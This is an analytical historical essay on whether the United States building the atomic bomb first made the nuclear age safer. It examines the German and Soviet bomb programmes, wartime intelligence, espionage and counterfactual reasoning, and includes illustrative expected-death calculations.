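# Did American First Possession of the Atomic Bomb Make the Nuclear Age Safer?

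## What happened between 1939 and 1949, and what would "safer" mean?

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945, dropped two more on Japanese cities the next month, and had no nuclear rival until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Historians and political scientists still disagree about whether this order of events made the following decades safer than they would otherwise have been. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how close Germany came to building a bomb, and the rest is about which alternative history to compare with the actual one.

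### From fission to the Soviet test

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons (the uncharged particles in an atom's core) and found that the uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, explains that the pieces weighed less than the original nucleus because the missing mass had turned into energy. This splitting, which physicists named fission, also released spare neutrons that could split further nuclei, releasing more neutrons in a chain reaction. A controlled chain reaction could supply heat and power, while an uncontrolled one could produce an enormous explosion.

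The idea was hard to keep secret. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it. After news of fission became public in January 1939, three other physicists had the same idea within about a week of each other, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a study of the wartime bomb programmes by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. A French team published the key measurements that spring, and on 29 April the Germans held a secret meeting on fission.

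Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. Roosevelt approved uranium research in October because, as Gosling tells it, he would not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon.

Not much came of it for two years. In July 1941 British scientists concluded in the MAUD report that a bomb was feasible (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the report to 2 July). They sent a copy to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He made the case for a bomb to Ernest Lawrence, the leading experimental physicist at Berkeley,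 and both pressed it on Washington. According to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, Roosevelt approved production of the bomb on 19 January 1942, and that August the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name.

Ord puts the cost of the whole American effort up to the end of August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about nine days of American war spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion to the end of that year, excluding what the Air Forces spent adapting bombers. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, close to one in a thousand Americans.

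Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and on 9 August another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Japan surrendered five days later. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *A Brief Description* (2014) gives the yields as equivalent to 16,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT. The foundation, a joint Japanese and American body that follows the survivors' health, estimates that more than 110,000 people in Hiroshima and more than 70,000 in Nagasaki had died by the end of December 1945. Other counts differ a good deal. Six months after the bombing, the Japanese authorities estimated that 78,000 and 27,000 had been killed, but listed the missing separately, according to a 1967 United Nations report quoted in Atomic Archive's *How Many Were killed?*

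American proposals for international control of atomic research failed at the United Nations in 1946. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Five months later, President Truman ordered faster work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon.

### The weapons, and deterrence

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, and the hard part in the 1940s was obtaining the material. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and separating it from the rest took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The alternative was plutonium, which is made in nuclear reactors. It is easier to purify but needs a much more difficult bomb design, in which explosives crush a ball of the metal.

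A hydrogen bomb, the weapon Truman wanted in 1950, uses a fission bomb to fuse light atoms and can release hundreds of times the energy of the 1945 bombs. Long-range missiles, which arrived at the end of the 1950s, could carry such warheads between continents in about half an hour, while bombers took many hours. In 1958 a secret subcommittee of the US National Security Council estimated that a Soviet attack with 553 weapons in 1961 would kill about 50 million of 179 million Americans. The National Security Archive, which describes the study, compares the attack's total explosive power to more than 130,000 Hiroshima bombs.

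Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. It works only if the attacker believes the victim could still strike back, so a country that relies on it needs forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Mutual nuclear deterrence could not exist during the American monopoly, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons.

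### The argument

The case for American first possession is a version of the general argument that if a dangerous technology is coming anyway, the more responsible party should get it first. People now also make this "better us first" argument about advanced artificial intelligence. For the bomb, the argument has five premises.

1. The bomb was coming anyway.
2. A worse owner might have been first.
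3. The first owner was restrained.
4. The use of the bomb in 1945 taught the world what it does.
5. Deterrence then held.

The conclusion is that the nuclear age was safer than it would have been with another first owner, or with none until later.

Ord's history supports the first premise up to a point. Five powers (Britain, Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States) had bomb programmes during the war, but only the United States gave its programme anything like the resources required. Japan's grew to about 100 researchers, and the Soviet one had about 20 scientists in 1943. This is good evidence that somebody would have built a bomb eventually, but much weaker evidence that anybody else would have done so by 1945. The American project also helped other countries build bombs sooner, and so brought closer some of the danger the Americans were trying to escape. Soviet spies learned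 from it, and Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, which governments had been reluctant to bet on.

The third and fourth premises are in tension. The lesson in the fourth came from bombings that killed at least 180,000 people, so "restrained" can only describe American conduct after August 1945, and a defender of the argument has to count those deaths against any gain in safety. It is also not obvious that the lesson depended on which country dropped the bombs.

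Deterrence might have held between two armed rivals no matter which of them got the bomb first. If so, the American lead does not explain its success. The fifth premise supports the conclusion only if deterrence worked better because the United States was first.

### Safer than what?

Asking whether American first possession made the nuclear age "safer" means comparing what happened with what might have happened otherwise. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, observed that scholars of politics routinely judge a causal claim against an imagined case in which the supposed cause is absent. For the bomb, there are at least five such cases.

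- Germany gets the bomb first, during the war.
- The Soviet Union gets it first, some time after the war.
- Nobody builds it in wartime, and several states reach it at about the same time in the 1950s.
- The United States is first but does not use it on cities.
- The United States is first and then puts its materials and plants under shared international control.

The German, Soviet and 1950s cases change who was first, so they bear directly on the "better us first" argument. The other two keep the American lead but change what the Americans did with it, so they help show whether any benefit came from the lead itself or from particular decisions in Washington. A person can think that American possession was better than German possession but worse than shared control.

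Which world is safer also depends on the measure. The obvious one is the yearly chance of nuclear use, and even a small chance accumulates. A steady 1 per cent a year gives a 55 per cent chance of at least one use over eighty years (1 − 0.99⁸⁰). But this measure treats all uses alike. Expected deaths, which multiply the chance of each kind of war by the number of people it would kill, can give the opposite ranking. Suppose, with invented figures, that one world has a 2 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and another has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a war that kills 50 million. Nuclear use is twenty times as likely in the first world, but expected deaths are 2,000 a year there and 50,000 a year in the second.

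Accidents need a separate count because they depend on how many weapons there are and how people handle them. Another danger is domination by one state, which death counts don't measure. An unscrupulous government with a monopoly might rule by threat without exploding a bomb. Few people would call a world under a German monopoly safe, even though it could look quite peaceful on the first measure.

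### What people could know at the time

The decision to build the bomb could have been reasonable even if the fear behind it was mistaken. According to Gosling, the Germans were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Allies did not learn of this lack of progress until the ALSOS intelligence mission in 1944. Fission had been discovered in Germany, and Einstein noted in his letter that Germany had stopped selling uranium. On that evidence, racing Germany to build a bomb looked like a sensible precaution in 1939 and still did in 1942.

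But this excuse has limits. Ord finds it surprising that the Americans and the British, whose main motive was fear of a German bomb, seem to have done so little spying on the German programme before the Normandy landings, though they did sabotage the Norwegian plant that supplied it with heavy water, a material for reactors. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew, but they could have tried harder to learn more. The original reason for the project also disappeared when Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the Trinity test.

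### How to test a "what if"

Since each of the five alternative worlds is a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened had one earlier event gone differently, the argument needs some way to tell the good accounts from the merely convenient ones. The usual starting point is a list of six tests that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin drew up. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, ask for the following:

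1. Clarity: state exactly what changes and what should follow from it, and change one cause at a time.
2. Consistency between the assumptions: the principles that connect the change to the result must fit with each other and with the change itself.
3. The smallest possible rewrite: alter as few established historical facts as you can.
4. Agreement with well-established theory.
5. Agreement with well-established statistical patterns.
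6. Testable implications: the connecting principles should also fit other, real cases.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow gives an example of how the second test can expose a flaw in an argument. One might argue that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 instead of blockading the island, because he was more hawkish than Kennedy. But that same hawkishness might well have led him to send American forces into the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had brought down Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in, and so no missile crisis.

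Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, thinks that some of the tests are too strict, and that the fourth is hard to apply because international relations has no generally accepted theories. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, questions the third test on the grounds that a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, although it leaves fewer actual cases for comparison. Both points matter here. People who credit deterrence with the long peace and people who credit moral revulsion will imagine the same alternative world differently, and there is no settled theory to decide between them.

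Long chains of events are a bigger problem. Lebow points out that if an imagined history needs five steps, each with an even chance, its outcome has a probability of about 3 per cent. Cancelling Oliphant's flight is a small change to history. Had he stayed in Britain, the American programme might have started later and the war might have ended without a bomb. But for several states to reach the bomb together in the 1950s, one must also suppose that nobody else would have persuaded Washington to act, that the delay would have lasted long enough, and that Congress would not have paid for the project in peacetime.

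In *Hiroshima and Nuclear Counterfactuals*, published in Genealogies of Modernity, the political scientist Andrew Latham imagines that America has the bomb and does not use it. Truman's military chiefs advise against using it, he lets Japan keep its emperor, and Japan surrenders. The Soviet Union invades anyway and takes the north of the country, and in 1950 North Japan attacks South Japan. Latham has the chiefs advising "President Truman" in February 1945, when Roosevelt was still in office, but this error is easy to fix. The scenario is useful because it does not assume that sparing Japan the bomb would lead to a better world. It ends where the fourth premise would matter most, with a new war in Asia and an American president who has never seen what the bomb does to a city.

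In a counterfactual, later events can also reverse the imagined change. Lebow gives the example of a successful Spanish invasion of England in 1588, which two historians think the English would have undone fairly soon, once a weaker king ruled Spain. The same may be true of the nuclear cases. If the Soviet Union had tested a bomb a year or two before the United States, the Americans would presumably have followed, and by the late 1950s the two might have faced each other with much the same arsenals. In that case, American priority would have mattered mostly because of the few years when only the United States had the bomb, and any habits and institutions those years left behind.

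## Could Nazi Germany have built the bomb first?

Germany had no atomic bomb in 1945, and its physicists had never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Historians disagree about why, and about whether different decisions could have produced a German bomb in time to matter. The premise that a worse owner might have got the bomb first depends on the answer.

### How far the project got

In April 1939 the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck told the German military that nuclear physics would probably yield an explosive far more powerful than any in use. Plokhy recounts in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that Harteck added that the first country to use it would have "an unsurpassable advantage". A small group of scientists, the Uranium Club, formed that month. Around the outbreak of war the Army Ordnance Office, which developed and procured weapons, took over the work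 and called in leading physicists, including the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg.

The German project stayed far smaller than the Manhattan Project, which had 125,000 workers. According to Popp and de Klerk's *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023), fewer than 100 people worked on it, scattered over 22 institutes in 12 cities, and it cost about 10 million Reichsmarks in total. They convert this to $2 million, a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's cost. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, it would be $4 million, or one five-hundredth.

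The turning point came in the winter of 1941–42, when setbacks in Russia forced the army to concentrate on weapons that could be ready within about nine months. A uranium bomb plainly couldn't be, so the army handed the project back to the civilian Reich Research Council. In June 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, who concluded that no atomic bomb would be available during the war. Speer then backed the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks.

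German reactor research continued, and Popp and de Klerk count 22 experiments between 1940 and 1945. The early ones paired uranium oxide with paraffin because the Germans had almost no heavy water. By 1943 the Berlin group was working with 1.5 tonnes of it, according to the list in Popp (2021), *Why Hitler Did Not Have Atomic Bombs*. For a while the two sides were roughly level. A test in Leipzig in about May 1942 produced more neutrons than were put in, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the same a month or two later. By December Fermi had 350 tonnes of graphite and about 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, and his reactor ran without an outside source of neutrons. The last German attempt, at Haigerloch in March 1945, used 1.5 tonnes of uranium. The South African Military History Society reports that it did not reach a self-sustaining reaction even after the team had added all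 its heavy water.

### Why there was no German bomb

A lack of resources only partly explains why Germany did not build a bomb. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) compare Germany's resources with what the Manhattan Project spent, and they rule out a uranium bomb. The American uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost $1.2 billion and by the end of the war were using almost 1 per cent of American electricity, while Germany generated less than a third as much power as the United States. Plutonium was cheaper. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, cost about $390 million, roughly half as much as Germany's V-2 rocket. Germany could therefore probably have paid for a small plutonium programme if it had given up the V-2.

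A shortage of time would have been harder for Germany to overcome. The plutonium route to a bomb became apparent in June 1940, when two American physicists published their work on the new elements that form when uranium absorbs neutrons. To change the course of the war, Germany would have needed several bombs before the Normandy landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. In the Frisch–Peierls memorandum of March 1940, two refugee physicists in Britain first explained why a bomb was practicable, and the Allies then took more than five years to reach the Trinity test. Germany would have had to go faster, under air attack and with very little uranium metal. It made less than 14 tonnes in the whole war, while one American pilot reactor held 100 tonnes. Popp and colleagues think that a few plutonium bombs were "not totally impossible but very unlikely", and possible only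 if a large project had begun by about mid-1940.

Germany had the least reason to begin one then, because it had just defeated France and nobody in authority thought that it needed a new kind of weapon. The historian Mark Walker has argued since the 1980s that the bomb was a low priority because a wonder weapon seemed unnecessary while Germany was winning and beyond its means once it wasn't. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's latest book, notes that the decisive months for both sides were autumn 1941 to mid-1942, when the Germans decided that a bomb would take too long and the Allies decided that it might settle a long war. Germany's handling of uranium also suggests that the bomb was a low priority. Germany took 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from Belgium during the war, and according to Popp and de Klerk none of it went to the nuclear scientists.

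Another explanation is scientific error. For decades historians blamed the physicist Walther Bothe, whose measurements persuaded the army to give up graphite, the material that Fermi used, and rely on scarce heavy water. But research led by Patrick Park at Princeton found that Fermi's own tests in January 1941 were just as discouraging, according to EPJ, a family of European physics journals. American graphite became usable only after an unusually pure raw material was discovered in Pennsylvania later that year.

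The Germans' ignorance about the bomb itself is harder to excuse. In February 1942 the army compiled a long report on the project. Its technical chapters, which drew on about 140 secret papers, contain nothing on plutonium and almost nothing on how a bomb would work. Walker writes that nobody in Britain or the United States had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics by the summer of 1942 either. Reed rejects the comparison because the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the MAUD report had covered the main questions by mid-1941. Reed's argument is stronger, since the Germans had no equivalent document to show a minister.

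The last explanation is that the scientists did not want to succeed. Much of the evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the Allies interned ten German scientists from July 1945 and secretly recorded them. *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published by the online archive German History in Documents and Images, covers the night they learned of Hiroshima. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, said they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, replied that he did not believe that. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, called the claim absurd and recalled a meeting in September 1939 at which senior physicists had insisted that the work must be done.

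Other remarks that night suggest more ordinary motives. Heisenberg said the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. Bagge thought they would have lost their heads if Germany had spent 10 billion marks and got nothing.

Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), treats Weizsäcker's claim as the beginning of a legend. In a few hours the men went from disbelief to asking whether they could have built a bomb, and then whether they had wanted to. The next day Max von Laue, the only one of them who had not worked on uranium, wrote to his son that basically none of them had wanted to put such a weapon in Hitler's hands. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project at the end, warned that they must not admit in front of Englishmen that they had not tried hard enough. The recordings are good evidence that these men had no secret bomb design, because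 their astonishment was genuine and Heisenberg was still making errors in his calculations a week later. Walker cautions that some of their confusion arose because the first BBC reports gave little detail. The recordings are poor evidence of what the men had wanted during the war, since the speakers already had reputations to protect.

Popp and de Klerk therefore base their case for reluctance on what the scientists did not do. In spring 1940 Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice for a cheap reactor test and asked for all the available uranium. He needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide but received 185 kilograms. Germany also built almost no cyclotrons, the particle accelerators that produced the first traces of plutonium in America. When Speer offered to build large ones, Heisenberg declined. Popp and de Klerk conclude that the scientists avoided success so that politicians would not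 take an interest.

Missing work cannot establish a motive, though. The same article describes scientists who were exempt from military service, had unusual freedom and did not want to draw attention to themselves. They might well have been just as slow without any scruples about the bomb. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk also listed the decision against graphite as suspicious, but in their 2026 paper with Reed they call it correct. That paper concludes that we "will never know" whether the physicists held back out of distaste for the regime.

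Popp and Walker disagree sharply about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker argues that they worked as hard as they could with what they had, while Popp and colleagues answer that a bomb programme never started, so it could not fail. The dispute matters for the scientists' reputations, but less for whether Germany could have built the bomb first. On either account, a German bomb in time for the war would have required a large project in 1940 that nobody in power had asked for, followed by four years of very good luck.

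### What the Allies believed

None of this was visible from outside. In May 1940 the *New York Times* falsely reported on its front page that Germany had ordered every scientist in the field to drop all other research. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Speer ruled out a wartime bomb that month. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian émigré physicist, warned that Germany might finish six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. These estimates were based on respect for German physics, not knowledge of what the Germans were doing.

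German journals, available in libraries, provided better evidence. They published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, co-author of the 1940 memorandum, followed the journals from Britain for the first few years and found no sign of a crash programme. He and Klaus Fuchs, a colleague later revealed to be a Soviet spy, looked again in August 1942 and were not alarmed. Popp and colleagues doubt that the Americans ever made a systematic study of this kind. Such a study would not have settled the matter, because a government hiding a bomb project might deliberately keep publishing papers. Robert Oppenheimer raised that possibility in March 1944, when a formerly secret German paper on uranium appeared in print.

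By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not leading to a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to rule one out, since the Germans had uranium and had shown an early interest. By June, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was describing the race to congressmen in the past tense. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies into Europe, found the first direct proof. In late November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured papers and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one soon. Groves was satisfied only in the spring of 1945, when the mission had seized the German materials and scientists.

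### What a late German bomb could have done

London was the most likely target, and the scientists at Farm Hall named it. Getting a bomb there would have been difficult. The V-2 carried a warhead of about one tonne, and each of the bombs dropped on Japan weighed more than four, so the Germans would have needed a heavy aircraft that could get through Allied air defences. Attacking an American city would have been much harder.

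At Farm Hall, the reactor physicist Karl Wirtz thought that a German atomic bomb would have obliterated London without winning the war, and that the Allies would then have dropped atomic bombs on Germany. One or two German bombs in the winter of 1944–45 would probably have had a similar result. Several bombs in the spring of 1944, when the invasion fleet was crowded into English ports, could have been far more serious, and even a credible threat might have delayed the landings.

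The plants needed for a German bomb would have been vulnerable to Allied bombing. Weizsäcker conceded at Farm Hall that if Germany had made an effort on the American scale, the Allies "would have smashed up the factories". Bombing had already disrupted Germany's small uranium enrichment effort. Popp and colleagues think that the reactors and chemical plants would have had to go into caverns, and that the regime would probably have used prisoners to run them without proper protection. The V-2 programme used about 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers, and a third of them died. A serious German attempt might have killed thousands of people without producing a bomb.

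### Was the race worth running?

The Allies had to decide before they knew any of this, so a fair test of the decision uses the odds as they looked at the time. Let *p* be the chance of a German bomb before Germany's defeat, and *q* the chance that an Allied bomb would then have prevented its use. *H* is the harm of that use, and *C* is the harm of starting the nuclear age earlier than it would otherwise have started. On these terms, building is justified if

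*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

All the values below are illustrative. Suppose *q* is 50 per cent and each extra year of the nuclear age adds 50,000 expected deaths, as in the earlier invented example of a rare but vast war.

| Illustrative case | *H* (deaths) | *C* (deaths) | *pqH* at *p* = 10% | *pqH* at *p* = 0.1% | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb arrives one year earlier; Germany attacks several cities | 2 million | 50,000 | 100,000: build | 1,000: do not build | 5% |
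| Bomb arrives ten years earlier; Germany attacks several cities | 2 million | 500,000 | 100,000: do not build | 1,000: do not build | 50% |
| Bomb arrives ten years earlier; German bombs prolong or win the war | 20 million | 500,000 | 1,000,000: build | 10,000: do not build | 5% |

If *p* was 0.1 per cent, the project fails in every row of the table. If it was 10 per cent, the answer depends on how bad a German bomb would have been and how much sooner nuclear weapons arrived because of the project. Scientists who shared Compton's view in 1942 would have put *p* well above 10 per cent and, with Hitler as the enemy, *H* very high, so their support for the project was reasonable.

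The value of *q* is more doubtful than it looks. On Compton's dates, Germany would have had bombs a year before the United States, so an American bomb could not have deterred the first German attack. It might have deterred later ones, though Hitler was hard to deter in a losing war. If *q* is 10 per cent instead of 50, each break-even figure rises fivefold, and a *p* of 10 per cent no longer justifies building the bomb in any row.

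In the third row, where *p* is 10 per cent, good intelligence would have saved an extra 450,000 expected lives. Building without knowing whether the German project was real saves 500,000 on balance (1,000,000 − 500,000), while a government that found out first, and built only if the project was real, would save 950,000 (10% × (10,000,000 − 500,000)). The Allies made little effort to find out before 1943. They could also have repeated the calculation as the evidence came in. By December 1944 *p* was close to zero, and fear of Germany no longer justified finishing the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, was the only scientist there who left for that reason. For the others, the war with Japan had become the reason to continue.

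*C* is the hardest value to estimate. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Are you really in a race?* calls the wartime race the same kind of mistake as the later "missile gap" and suggests it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. It assumes that Washington would not have run a crash programme if many scientists had not feared a German bomb and pressed for one, and adds that the cost would have been harder to justify after the war. Walker goes further, arguing that without that fear there would have been no American bomb in 1945, and without Hiroshima no comparable Soviet effort. If they are right, *C* was large. But if some other government would have built the bomb within two or three years anyway, the Manhattan Project brought the danger forward only a little, and *C* could even be negative if that government would have handled the bomb worse.

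## What if the Soviet Union had been first, or nobody before the 1950s?

If the United States had not built the bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union would probably have been the next country to make a serious attempt. How soon it could have succeeded depends on how much the Soviet program was a response to the American one.

### The Soviet programme

Soviet physicists began with much the same knowledge as physicists elsewhere. Between 1939 and 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, from Abram Ioffe's Leningrad school of physics, worked out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. In an unpublished 1941 paper they calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. David Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that they relied on a paper Rudolf Peierls had published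 in a Cambridge journal. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum drew on the same paper. Soviet work on reactors was weaker. Ord notes that the Soviets considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator (the material that slows neutrons down), so they concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium.

The German invasion of June 1941 stopped nearly all of this. That autumn John Cairncross, a British official recruited by the Soviets, sent Moscow the findings of the MAUD report. Stalin's government did nothing with them. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear research, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a nuclear programme. On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered an investigation into whether a uranium bomb was possible.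 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, doubted that one could be ready before the war ended.

The Soviet bomb project stayed small. Holloway puts its staff in early 1945 at about 1,000 or fewer, and in May Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more. By then Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, reports that they still felt no urgency, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had told them when the Americans planned to test a bomb.

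On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that launched a crash programme to build the bomb. Holloway calls Hiroshima a shock to him, while the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, plays down the surprise because he had long known about the Western research. Both may be right, since Stalin could have known about the weapon without grasping what it would do to his position. His spending is the better guide to what he believed, and he spent little on the bomb until after Hiroshima.

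After that he spared no resources. More than 600,000 people worked in the programme in 1951, according to official figures, nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 more worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the plants and laboratories. According to a review of Holloway in the New York Review of Books, prisoners did much of the mining and building, and few ever went free.

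Uranium was the main obstacle to a Soviet bomb. In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where they would get enough. Khariton had found 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in a German town that spring, which Kurchatov said saved a year on the first reactor, and in 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. The experimental reactor started in December 1946 and the first plutonium-producing reactor in June 1948. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, later than the 1947 date Kurchatov had originally promised but earlier than the Americans expected. According to Houghton, in a University of Maryland dissertation, American officials and scientists had agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date.

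### What the spies supplied

The most valuable early information came in March 1943, when Kurchatov learned from intelligence that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium. Later reports from Los Alamos explained that plutonium fissions spontaneously, so a simple gun-type bomb would fizzle. Fuchs also described in detail the implosion design that a plutonium bomb needs instead. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to be quick.

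Some of the information that helped the Soviet bomb project was public. The American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of its own project, in August 1945. The second edition left out a sentence about reactor poisoning, a process that can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

Ord reports that historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes arrived at two years by reasoning that without spies the Soviets would have discovered the plutonium route only in August 1945. Carnegie Quarterly estimates a slightly larger effect, with the Soviet bomb arriving in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can estimate the time saved reliably. The Soviet scientists redid all the work because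 they did not trust the reports, and most of the labour in making a bomb is producing the fissile material.

Rhodes also reasons from when the Soviets learned about plutonium, rather than when they could act on that knowledge. In 1943 they had a couple of tonnes of uranium, but a graphite reactor needed about 50. Much of the two-year head start therefore went unused, and one year seems a safer guess than two. The record may still change. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that two historians identified Oscar Seborer as another spy at the heart of the project, but that the files that would show what he worked on remained secret.

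All these estimates compare the real Soviet programme with one that had no spies, in a world where Hiroshima still happened. If there had been no American bomb, the programme would have lacked both the stolen secrets and the incentive that Hiroshima provided.

### The Soviet Union first

A Soviet bomb before an American one requires a change that slows the Americans without slowing the Soviets. There are three ways to try.

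Stalin could have launched a crash programme during the war, but he would have had to order it in 1942, with German troops deep inside the country, for a weapon his own chief scientist expected to come too late for the war. Even if he had given the order, the programme would have had no uranium.

The Americans could have stayed with their small uranium committee. But then Los Alamos would not have existed, Soviet spies would have had little to steal beyond the British work, and Stalin would not have been frightened by Hiroshima into spending heavily on a bomb. A Soviet laboratory of 1,000 people might have gone on for years. This scenario fails the consistency test, because the change that removes the American bomb also removes most of what produced the Soviet one in 1949.

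The third version is the most plausible. Suppose Japan had surrendered in the spring of 1945, and Congress had then cut off money for a bomb that nobody had tested. Soviet spies would already have reported the main ideas. But Stalin had those reports in real life and did not act on them until a bomb went off, so in this version he would have had to act with less provocation. The Americans would also have kept their plants, their scientists and some plutonium, so a Soviet test would probably have led to an American one within months.

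It is therefore very hard to construct a scenario with a long Soviet monopoly. The United States needed just under three years to get from its full commitment in September 1942 to the Trinity test. A Soviet test would have given Congress a strong reason to fund the same effort, so three years is a fair upper estimate for a Soviet monopoly, compared with the four years of the real American one.

What Stalin would have done with those years is much less certain. He did not expect a major war soon, but thought that Germany and Japan would recover and that another world war might come in fifteen to thirty years. He demobilised much of his army from 1945 to 1947, and The New York Review of Books reports that none of the Soviet documents Holloway had seen mentioned a plan for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe. Those documents were only part of the archives, so this is weak evidence that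 no such plan existed.

On the other side, Stalin saw the bomb as a tool of pressure. He assumed the Americans would use their monopoly to shape the peace settlement, and he told his colleagues that if the West could intimidate the Soviet Union, it would keep doing so. Since he expected atomic blackmail from others, he would probably have tried it himself. Soviet military planners under Stalin also treated fission bombs as larger versions of ordinary ones, which might have made it easier to use them.

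Berlin and Korea give some evidence of how Stalin took risks. In both cases he pushed until war with the United States became a serious possibility, and then held back. In June 1948 he cut the land routes to West Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. It had 56 that year, and Carnegie Quarterly says Fuchs's reports had shown Stalin how few there were. He let the Western airlift continue for eleven months without shooting at it. In 1950, after the first Soviet test, he approved North Korea's invasion of the South, but left the ground fighting to North Korea and later China. Having the bomb may have made him bolder, though the communist victory in China and the departure of American troops from South Korea also changed his calculations.

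That pattern is weak evidence about a Soviet monopoly, because Stalin always faced an opponent with more bombs. A Soviet monopoly would also have added to the Soviet army's advantage in Europe, which the American monopoly partly offset. The French and West German governments would have had good reason to give in to Soviet demands even if no bomb was ever dropped.

The one real case of a Soviet lead was in long-range missiles. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that the Soviet Union tested one in August 1957, fifteen months before the first fully successful American test. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, boasted that his factories turned missiles out "like sausages", but in 1961 American intelligence counted four. He used his apparent lead to make threats but did not build the force he would have needed to attack. However, he was more frightened of nuclear war than Stalin had been,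 and he faced an American arsenal of thousands of weapons, so his case helps only a little in judging what Stalin would have done with the first atomic bomb.

### Nobody before the 1950s

Another possibility is that nobody would have had the bomb before the 1950s. If Walker is right that the Soviet effort depended on Hiroshima, the delay could have been long. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that if the bomb had arrived only after Stalin died on 5 March 1953, countries might have agreed to limits on nuclear weapons, since Stalin's distrust was one of the reasons early proposals failed.

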